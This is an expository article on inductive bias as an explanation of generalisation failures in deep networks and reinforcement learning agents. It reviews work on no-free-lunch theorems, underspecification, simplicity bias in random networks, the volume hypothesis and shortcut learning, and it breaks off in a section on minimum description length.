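# Inductive bias as an explanation of generalisation failures in deep networks and reinforcement learning agents

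## What inductive bias is and why training performance does not settle generalisation

In machine learning, a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data equally well. The learner, whether a statistical procedure, a neural network or a game-playing agent, uses a limited set of examples to arrive at a rule that also covers other inputs, and the examples alone do not determine that rule. Researchers mostly cite inductive bias to explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples still do well on new inputs. It might equally explain failures. An image classifier can score well on its test set and badly once the pictures are pixelated, and a game-playing agent trained to fetch a coin can run past it to the end of the level. Perhaps each learned a rule that fitted its training but was not the one its designer intended.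 This leaves open whether the bias explains such failures or is only a name for them.

### Mitchell's argument

The standard argument that every learner needs a bias comes from a 1980 technical report by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review of the different senses of "bias", quotes Mitchell's definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another, other than strict consistency" with the training examples.

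Mitchell called the set of all rules that agree with every training example the version space. These rules disagree on other inputs, and a learner cannot use the training examples to choose among them because they all fit. Without some other basis for choosing, a learner can only store and repeat the examples, which gives it no predictions for new inputs. A learner that does make such predictions must therefore have used another basis, which is its inductive bias.

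An inductive bias is not necessarily a good one. As *AI Biases as Asymmetries* points out, the version space always contains a hypothesis that gets every new case wrong, so a learner whose bias is poorly suited to the new cases can do worse than random guessing.

An inductive bias can be a restriction on which rules a learner can represent. For example, a learner that only draws straight lines will never find a curved boundary. A bias can also be a preference among the rules the learner can represent, which Wilson (2025) calls a soft inductive bias in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. The preference matters more for deep networks, as a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) discuss this experiment at length in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Zhang's team replaced the labels in a standard set of photographs with random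 ones and trained ordinary image networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but failed on new images. When trained with the true labels, the same networks fitted the training set and also did well on new images. The networks can therefore represent rules that fit the training set but fail on new images, so limits on what they can represent don't explain why they avoid such rules when the labels are real.

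### Eight bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a small example. A learner wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from whether it is hot, whether its colour is bright and whether it reeks. These three yes-or-no features give eight possible bowls. The learner has tried the six that are not both hot and bright, and none was tasty. The other two bowls can be labelled in four ways, so four rules fit everything the learner has seen.

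| | Never tasty | Tasty if hot, bright and reeking | Tasty if hot, bright and not reeking | Tasty if hot and bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, bright, not reeking | no | no | yes | yes |
| Hot, bright, reeking | no | yes | no | yes |
| Share right for a learner that guesses "no" and "no" | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Share right for a learner that guesses "no" and "yes" | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Averaged over the four columns, each learner labels half of the unseen bowls correctly, and so would a learner that made either of the two remaining pairs of guesses. This is because, as the first two rows show, two of the four rules give "yes" and two give "no" at each unseen bowl, so any guess is right under exactly half of them. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state the general count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With *n* possible inputs, *m* of them observed, and *k*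 possible labels, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations, and at any unobserved input exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each label. Here those counts are 2² = 4 and 2¹ = 2.

Any other set of six labels would also leave four rules and an average of one half, so the average over all 256 possible labellings of the eight bowls is one half as well. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that every learner has the same expected error on inputs outside its training set when averaged evenly over all possible target functions, at least when predictions are scored only as right or wrong. Cross-validation tests several learners on held-back data and keeps the best, but on Wolpert's average it does no better than even anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst.

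The no-free-lunch theorem does not imply that all learners are equally good in practice, because real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible functions. If they were, a binary label for an unseen case would be equally likely to take either value however many examples one had collected, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat the even average as an assumption that learning is impossible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured the difference between real and random data using description length, the number of bits needed to state something. The chance that a random string can be shortened by twenty bits or more is below one in 500,000. But when they used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image datasets and many tabular datasets, most of the label sets shrank well below the size that random labels would need.

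The fact that the world is not uniform does not by itself justify a given learner. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says he never advocated the uniform distribution over problems, which served as a tool for proofs, and insists that performance depends on how well the learner is aligned with the problems it actually meets. Experience cannot supply that alignment from scratch. Ebtekar and colleagues argue this by applying the same counting argument to whole sequences of problems. Someone who has solved a thousand problems, but has no bias about how problems resemble one another, knows nothing about the next one.

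A weaker claim survives, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend without any averaging. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. This means a mismatched bias could cause a learner to fail, but it does not show that any actual failure happened this way.

### Where a network's bias comes from

A deep network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called weights. An optimiser, usually some form of gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. The network's inductive bias is implicit and, according to *The Relativity of Induction* (2020), emerges from the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser, the training procedure, the point at which training stops, any penalty on large weights and the measure of error.

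Architecture is the most familiar source of inductive bias. A convolutional network slides the same small filter over every part of an image, so when it learns to detect a pattern in one corner, it can detect it in the others too. Smaller design choices also matter, such as the activation function, the simple function each unit applies to its input.

The starting weights and the optimiser together determine which solution training reaches, even in a network with two weights. Suppose the network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results, and the only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount because the two inputs are equal, so it ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (2, 0) if it starts from (1, −1). Both networks have zero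 training error, but given the new input (1, 0), the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 2.

Larger linear models behave similarly. Gradient descent started from zero ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights. The theory is less complete for deep networks, but *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) collects similar results, in which the optimiser settles on one particular solution among many that fit. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) that engineers should choose optimisers with this in mind, as they already do with architectures. The usual scores can miss this effect. In the financial forecasting experiments of *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), networks trained with different optimisers learned different functions but had statistically indistinguishable test errors.

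Inductive bias also comes from how the input is encoded, before the network processes it. Agents that play Atari video games usually receive the screen in greyscale, shrunk from 210 × 160 pixels to 84 × 84, so two objects that differ only in hue may look identical to them. Earlier training is another source, and a large one for language models, because a network starts each new task with the weights it learned from previous data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) treats the way such a network extrapolates from a few new examples as its inductive bias.

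Training data fit the definition less neatly. A new example that rules out a previously fitting rule is evidence, not bias. But the order in which a network meets the same examples, and how often each one recurs, can affect which rule the network learns without changing which rules fit. The designer's choice of which situations to include can also affect this in a looser sense, because it determines the number of fitting rules from which the bias selects.

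### Underspecification and distribution shift

To evaluate a network, engineers set aside a random portion of the data, train on the rest and test on the portion set aside. This detects a network that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a rule that works throughout the data set and fails outside it, because the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. When the cases a system handles in use follow a different distribution from the training cases, researchers call this distribution shift and describe the new cases as out of distribution.

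Such a shift is risky when the training process is underspecified, meaning that it could return many different rules that score equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this condition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and their simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic. In the model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so both fit the early data. But about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first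 epidemic, and between 4 and 5 per cent at the peak of the second. When D'Amour's team fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

They then ran the experiment on real networks, training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images the copies were almost equally accurate, with an average of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test did little to predict which copies would be most accurate on corrupted images. On a separate set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual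 positions and settings, two copies gave different answers about half the time, compared with 16 per cent on the ordinary test.

The spread is good evidence of underspecification. But the seed cannot explain the fall from 76 to 20 per cent, because the fall occurred in all fifty copies. It may come from a bias that the copies share, or pixelation may destroy information that the classifier needs.

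Some failures can be explained without inductive bias. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in training but not reliably outside it. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which can rest on information missing from the photograph, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse in training. The remedy for such a failure is to change the data or what the designer measures. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a sound rule is among those that score best in training, but the score does not distinguish it from the others. Inductive bias is a candidate explanation only for failures of this second kind, so whether it applies in a given case depends on whether the sound rule and the learned rule scored equally well in training.

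### Learning from rewards

So far the examples have come from supervised learning, in which somebody supplies the right answer for every training input. In reinforcement learning nobody does. An agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and then the cycle repeats. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard terms. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, usually a probability for each action. The return is the total reward from some moment on, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

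G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from each situation if it follows its policy.

Many agents learn a policy, called the actor, together with a value function, called the critic. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to distinguish good actions from situations that were promising anyway. Suppose the critic estimates a return of 5 in some situation, and the actor takes an action after which the return is 8. Because the return was 3 higher than expected, the algorithm makes that action more probable in similar situations, by an amount proportional to the difference. If the return had been 4, the algorithm would have made the action less probable.

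A labelled data set is fixed before training begins, but a reinforcement learning agent's experience depends on its own actions. An agent that learns early on that moving right earns reward will mostly collect experience of moving right, and may never visit the places where a different habit would have earned more. Reward is also less informative than a label, because it reflects how well things went, not which action would have been best or which feature of the situation mattered. If the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, "go to the coin" and "go right" can earn the same return, so the training problem is underspecified in the sense that D'Amour's team described.

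Designers also add biases of their own. They often clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1 to stabilise learning. If all the rewards in a game are larger than 1, an agent trained on the clipped rewards learns to collect rewards as often as possible, regardless of their size. Hessel and colleagues list clipping as an inductive bias, along with a fixed discount factor and repeating each action several times. Clipping only loosely fits the definition used here, because it changes which policy scores best in training and does not just break ties between policies that score equally well. It is therefore best treated separately, since an agent that ignores a large reward because of clipping is doing what it was rewarded for in training.

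### Does "the bias caused it" explain anything?

One objection to explaining a failure by inductive bias is that the explanation only restates the failure. Suppose the oatmeal learner classifies a hot, bright, reeking bowl as tasty, and it is not. On this objection, saying that the learner's inductive bias favoured the wrong rule is true by definition, because four rules fitted the data and inductive bias is whatever led the learner to choose one of them. The same explanation would have applied if it had returned any of the other three.

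Calling the bias a preference for simplicity may add little, because, as Ebtekar and colleagues note, any set of preferences can be described as a simplicity bias. If a learner gives a rule the prior probability *p*, one can devise a code in which that rule takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the rules the learner favours have the shortest descriptions. They also show that intuitions about simplicity can be hard to justify. In arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 18, the rules *f*(x) = x and *f*(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit the observations that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. They disagree at 0, where the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. Almost everyone prefers the first rule, but one cannot defend that choice by saying that the rule comes from a smaller family, since each belongs to a family of exactly 361 candidates.

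Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related criticism of current theories of deep learning. Classical statistics has theorems that connect the simplicity of a whole class of rules with a small gap between training and test error. Newer accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual rule a network finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no comparable theorem exists for this kind of simplicity, so these accounts use the word "simplicity" where the classical ones used a theorem. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Sterkenburg concludes that finding a bias towards simple rules in networks "can only be a starting point" for explaining why they generalise.

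That criticism applies most strongly to explanations of success, which must show why simple rules tend to be true. To explain a failure, one only has to show that the learner favours one rule over another that fits the training data equally well, and that the favoured rule fails in the new situation. But the evidence that the learner favours that rule must be independent of the failure itself, and three tests help to check whether it is.

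To avoid a circular explanation, the researcher should measure the bias before the failure, using a separate procedure. For instance, one can draw a network's weights at random and record which functions come up most often before any training. The researcher must also fix the measure in advance, because being free to choose a convenient encoding later would make the explanation circular again.

The second test is to change the bias while keeping the data fixed. If the bias is responsible, the system should then generalise differently. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by fitting new activation functions to each data set. They studied four kinds of problem, including cases of shortcut learning, where they suspected that a preference for simple functions did harm. Generalisation improved in all four, and they attribute the gains to more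 complex solutions. Because they searched for activation functions that would help, the result is evidence that the bias can matter, but weaker evidence of how often it does. The test is harder to run cleanly in reinforcement learning, because an agent with a different bias acts differently and so gathers different data, even when the levels and rewards stay the same.

Finally, the measured bias should predict behaviour on cases not used to measure it, such as a new data set or a new kind of shift. For example, Vafa and colleagues found that networks that scored higher on their measure of bias also did better on new tasks that required that bias.

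The fifty image classifiers pass only the second of these tests. Changing the seed with the data fixed changed how the networks handled pixelated images, so something besides the data affected their behaviour. But nobody had measured beforehand what distinguished one seed from another, and nobody could have predicted which of the fifty would do best.

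## Random networks on Boolean functions: the preference for simple functions

A network's inductive bias can be measured before the network sees any data. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network so small that its outputs for every possible input fit on two lines of text. It has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two layers of 40 units, and one output that is also 0 or 1. The units are ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

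Seven inputs of this kind can be combined in 2⁷ = 128 ways. A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each combination. Listing these values in a fixed order gives a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Valle Pérez's team checked that the network can represent almost all of them.

They then drew the weights at random, ran the untrained network on all 128 inputs and recorded the resulting string, repeating this up to ten billion times. Some functions came up again and again, whereas ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice if all functions were equally likely. The *r*-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7*r*), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸, so by this formula the most common function takes up about one draw in 90. Extended to all the functions, the formula implies probabilities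 that span 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can only show about the first ten.

Valle Pérez and colleagues use the term "parameter-function map" for the mapping from a network's weights to the function it computes. Many weight settings give the same function, and how often a function appears when weights are drawn at random measures how much of the weight space produces it.

### Measuring complexity

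The ideal measure of a string's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, but no algorithm can compute this in general. The team used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The method reads the string from one end and cuts it into "words", each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. A regular string needs few words. The complexity *K* is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times log₂(128) = 7. The two constant strings get the value 7.

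For example, if the 128 inputs are listed in counting order, the rule "copy the first input" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. This makes three words in either direction, so *K* = 21. The rule "copy the second input" is no more complicated, but it gives alternating blocks of 32 and needs four words, so *K* = 28. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the order of the list, which is not a property of the function. They found similar correlations with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function.

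When they plotted frequency against complexity, every common function was simple. The points lay under a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability of drawing the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. The bound works in one direction only. It excludes complex functions that are common, but allows simple functions that are rare. It also does not prove that a given map is biased, which is why the sampling was needed.

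### From random weights to trained networks

This shows a simplicity bias in untrained networks, but it does not show that the bias explains how trained networks generalise. Testing that requires changing the bias substantially and seeing what follows, which nobody had been able to do before Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They kept the seven inputs but used ten layers of 40 units and changed the activation function to tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Here the bias depends on σ_w, the spread of the random starting weights. At σ_w = 1 the bias is about as strong as in a ReLU network, and it weakens as σ_w rises to 8.

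They describe the bias in Bayesian terms. The prior, P(f), is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, which they estimated from 100 million draws. The posterior is the probability of f once the network fits a training set S. If the network must fit every example, Bayes' rule becomes very simple:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise.

P(S) is the sum of the prior probabilities of all the functions that fit the training data. The data rule out some functions but don't change the relative odds of the rest, so in this account the prior is the inductive bias.

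Mingard's team trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. For any such training set, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit the data, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The standard optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Plain SGD often failed to fit all the training examples, so the team used a variant that returns more often to the examples the network gets wrong.

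When the target function was simple, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8. The difference shrank as the target became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. The networks with σ_w = 1, which were more strongly biased towards simple functions, most often learned a function simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually learned a more complex one.

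### Why the bias has to be so strong

Even at σ_w = 8 the network strongly favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This preference is still too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions, since the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^K.

Suppose that the number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K, and that each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K). The two effects cancel, so a random network is as likely to compute some function of complexity 120 as some function of complexity 20. This is close to what the team measured at σ_w = 1. Now suppose that the probability is proportional to 2^(−0.9K). A single function of complexity 20 is still 2⁹⁰ times as probable as a single function of complexity 120. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions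 of complexity 120, so as a group they are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable. A learner with this prior will usually find a complex function that fits, and will do badly if the target is simple.

The same reasoning shows how a strong simplicity bias can lead to failure. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits *m* random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on one input in eight, it fits 64 examples about once in 5,000 times. But if it is also 13 bits simpler than the target, a prior of 2^(−K) makes it 2¹³ = 8,192 times as probable as the target before training. Averaged over training sets, the learner is then more likely to learn this wrong function than the right one. With 100 examples the target becomes much more likely, so the outcome depends on the amount of data as well as the bias.

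Mingard and colleagues used this formula, with some approximations, to predict how complex the learned functions would be. The predictions matched the main trends in networks trained from 1,000 different starting points, at both settings of σ_w. The formula contains no information about the optimiser, so this match suggests that the prior helps explain the difference between the two kinds of network, even though larger starting weights also change how training proceeds. This is a much better case of explanation by inductive bias than the fifty image classifiers, because the team measured the bias before training, changed it while keeping the task fixed and predicted the result.

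They found a similar pattern on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). Raising σ_w made networks generalise worse. On MNIST, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank when they made the task more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the training labels. They could not repeat the full calculation for images because the systems are too large.

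### Architecture or optimiser?

If a formula that ignores the optimiser can predict what training finds, the bias would seem to come from the parameter-function map, and so from the architecture. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, had argued this for larger networks. They trained a network a million times on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones, and identified each trained network by how it labelled 100 test images, for which there are about 10³⁰ possible labellings. They then compared how often each labelling appeared with how often it would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training set.

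Nobody can draw enough random networks to do this directly, so the team used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches a random network with infinitely wide layers. The same few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and this random sampler. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the sampler, so SGD gave no advantage on this task.

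Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on finite networks using "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network fits the training examples. They reported that these networks generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD when the two were compared at similar values of a normalised training loss. They proposed what is now called the volume hypothesis, that among all the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy much more volume than those that do not. On this view, SGD finds good solutions mainly because there are so many of them.

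Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the result to the starting weights. Chiang's team had drawn each weight uniformly from −1 to 1, which made the weights much larger than usual. A network with large weights produces large outputs, so as soon as it classifies the training examples correctly, its loss is close to zero and SGD almost stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on test images, against 82.8 per cent for guess and check. When Peleg and Hein used standard starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent. Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the classification.

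Further training with SGD improved the test accuracy of networks found by guess and check in almost all cases, even though these networks already fitted the training images. So for this task, the solutions that generalise best are a small fraction of those that fit the training images, and SGD moves towards them.

Peleg and Hein credit SGD with the benefit of width, because widening the networks improved those trained by SGD and left the random ones about the same. Adding layers made the random networks worse and the trained ones worse or no better, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. The effect of depth may depend on the setting. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, and finds that guess and check generalises better with more depth but not with more width.

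The main limitation of Peleg and Hein's experiment is that it could use at most 32 training images. Guess and check becomes impractical with larger training sets because a random labelling matches *n* yes-or-no labels only once in 2ⁿ tries on average. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the experiments against the volume hypothesis had used very little data, while a study in its favour by Yang and colleagues had used much more. They studied training sets in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images.

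The team used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm changes a few weights at a time, updates its estimates as it goes, and favours moves to combinations it estimates to be rare. The estimates are accurate once it visits all combinations about equally often. The team then used them to find the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image. Across three architectures and two image sets, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

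Most of the results would be consistent with each other if the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. However, Pakman's networks had weights restricted to +1 and −1, and 600 images is still a small training set.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) adds theoretical support for the architecture side. It considers a learner that picks uniformly at random from all the weight settings that fit the data, within fixed limits on the size of the weights. The paper proves that if a small network of width *w* and depth *d* can explain the data, then a large ReLU network of width *W* and depth *D* chosen in this way has an error of at most about *wdWD*/*n* after *n* examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is because the small network can be built into the large one in so many ways that the settings that behave like it far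 outnumber those that fit the data but generalise badly. With *w* = 10, *d* = 3, *W* = 1,000 and *D* = 10, *wdWD* is 300,000, far less than the large network's roughly ten million weights. The theorem shows that a network can generalise without help from the optimiser, but not that networks trained by SGD generalise for this reason.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume of weight space around individual trained networks and finds smaller volumes for networks that overfit than for networks that generalise. The estimates are approximate, and the paper calls its results only "broadly consistent" with the volume hypothesis.

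Whether the bias comes from the parameter-function map or the optimiser affects what to change to prevent a failure. If it comes from the map, replacing the optimiser will do little, and one has to alter the architecture or the data. If it comes from the optimiser, the starting weights and the training procedure are also worth adjusting. But both sides have mostly compared networks on new examples from the same source as the training data. Two methods that agree on those examples may still differ out of distribution, as the fifty image classifiers did on pixelated pictures.

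### Tasks on which a weaker bias does better

Mingard's team could weaken the simplicity bias but not strengthen it much, and weakening it always hurt performance on simple targets. Teney and colleagues fitted new activation functions to each data set and found real tasks on which a weaker bias helps. They started from the premise that the simplicity bias of ordinary networks comes largely from the ReLU, so a different activation function can give a network a prior that favours more complex functions.

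This improved generalisation on four kinds of problem that networks have long had trouble with: shortcut learning, data in tables, regression (predicting a number instead of a category) and algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic. But on image classification, the search produced activation functions almost identical to the ones engineers already use.

The last result makes the others more convincing, because gains that came merely from having an extra component to tune would probably appear on images as well. It also suggests that the standard simplicity bias suits image classification in particular, perhaps because researchers developed many standard methods on image tasks. A preference for simple functions is therefore a plausible cause of some failures, but one has to show for each task that the function the network misses is more complex than the one it finds.

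### From seven inputs to large networks

Referees disagreed about the small scale of the Boolean experiments. In the *Peer Review File* for the 2025 paper, one referee called the combination of seven inputs, ten layers and 40 units per layer "extremely unrealistic" and recommended rejection. Mingard and colleagues replied that nothing fundamental changes in a bigger network, that the infinitely wide limit gives very similar results, and that physicists learned a great deal about magnets from the Ising model, which is just as simplified. Another referee thought the small setting was a strength because the researchers could control it finely.

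The reply deals well with the width of the network, but less well with what an infinitely wide network leaves out. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) note in the preprint of their paper that an infinitely wide network does not learn features, meaning that training does not change how its inner layers represent the inputs. Finite networks do learn features, and they write in the published version that this probably helps explain why deep networks outperform other methods on large data sets. A bias that arises during feature learning would not appear in a sample of random weights.

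Measuring complexity is also harder in a large network. A Boolean function of seven inputs is a string of 128 bits, so one can estimate its description length by compressing the string. Nobody can list an image classifier's answers for every possible image, so the team used the share of inputs that lie close to a point where the classification changes. This is a reasonable stand-in for description length, but a rule could be simple by one measure and complex by the other. An agent trained by reinforcement learning needs yet another measure for the complexity of its policy.

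The prior in these experiments is harder to apply to large language models, because it describes networks with random weights, whereas a language model starts a new task with weights from earlier training. A rule that is simple for a random network may therefore not be the one the language model finds most easily. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser introduces, beyond the simplicity bias present before training.

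## Coloured digits: when a network relies on a shortcut

A preference for simple rules becomes harmful when the simplest rule that fits the training data relies on a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep networks are of this kind, which they called shortcut learning. For example, networks that recognise cows on grass often fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and could make a reasonable guess from how common pneumonia was there.

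The simplest example from Geirhos and colleagues is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. One could sort the pictures by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. All three rules work on the training pictures and on test pictures of the same kind. The network learned to use position, and it did no better than random guessing once position no longer predicted the answer. Inductive bias decided the outcome here. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut because of its design.

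Real shortcuts are usually less reliable. Grass predicts cows well but not perfectly, so a rule based on grass fits the training data slightly worse than a rule based on the animal. An inductive bias that only chooses between rules that fit equally well cannot explain why a network would prefer the one that fits worse. To explain that, we also need to know how much training accuracy a network gives up for a simpler rule.

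### Texture or shape?

The best-known claim about shortcuts in image networks is that the networks recognise objects by texture, whereas people use shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 per cent of the time.

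The team then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. The preference for texture was therefore not a fixed property of the architecture, which had not changed. A network can also do fairly well on ordinary ImageNet without learning shapes. A modified network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of the ordinary photographs, but for only 10 per cent of the repainted ones.

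Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) re-examined the claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They objected that the mixed pictures show which cue a network follows when two cues conflict, not how much it needs each cue to recognise an ordinary photograph. The pictures also gave texture an advantage, because it covered the background as well as the object and included some colour and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

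Burgert's team instead weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A coarse grid mostly destroys the overall outline, and a fine grid also destroys the shapes of parts.

| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture smoothed | Shuffled, coarse grid | Shuffled, fine grid |
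|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

This evidence suggests that the basic network relied mainly on the shapes of parts, and that a better training procedure considerably reduced this reliance without any change to the architecture. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

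Later work has not settled the matter. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, built a cleaner set of shape and texture pictures and scored ResNet-50's preference for texture at 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures. But Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, pointed out that shuffling may destroy more useful information than smoothing does. They estimated how much harder each kind of damage made it to separate the categories, then compared blurred and distorted pictures at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests that the networks relied more on texture. The estimate of damage depends on a particular set of hand-designed image features, so it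 is also open to dispute.

The idea of a built-in bias towards texture has therefore not held up well, although ImageNet networks may still rely heavily on texture. Photographs make the question hard to answer because nobody knows how accurate or how complicated a pure texture rule would be. An experimenter can control both with artificial data.

### The cost of a rule and the cost of its errors

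In 2026 a team of researchers used description length to predict when a network will rely on a shortcut, and tested the predictions on coloured digits. They started from the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as compression. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of *N* training images to a receiver who already has the images. The sender can transmit a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever information the receiver needs to correct the rule's errors. The total cost of this two-part code is

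total bits = L + N × c,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and c is the average number of bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained. If the rule gives the correct label a probability of *p*, that label costs −log₂(*p*) bits. A label predicted with certainty costs nothing, and a label that the rule gives a probability of one half costs 1 bit. A rule that is right three times in four, and gives its answers a probability of 75 per cent, leaves 0.81 bits per label on average.

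The preferred rule has the lowest total. Choosing it is the same as choosing the most probable rule after seeing the data, if each rule's prior probability is proportional to 2^(−L).

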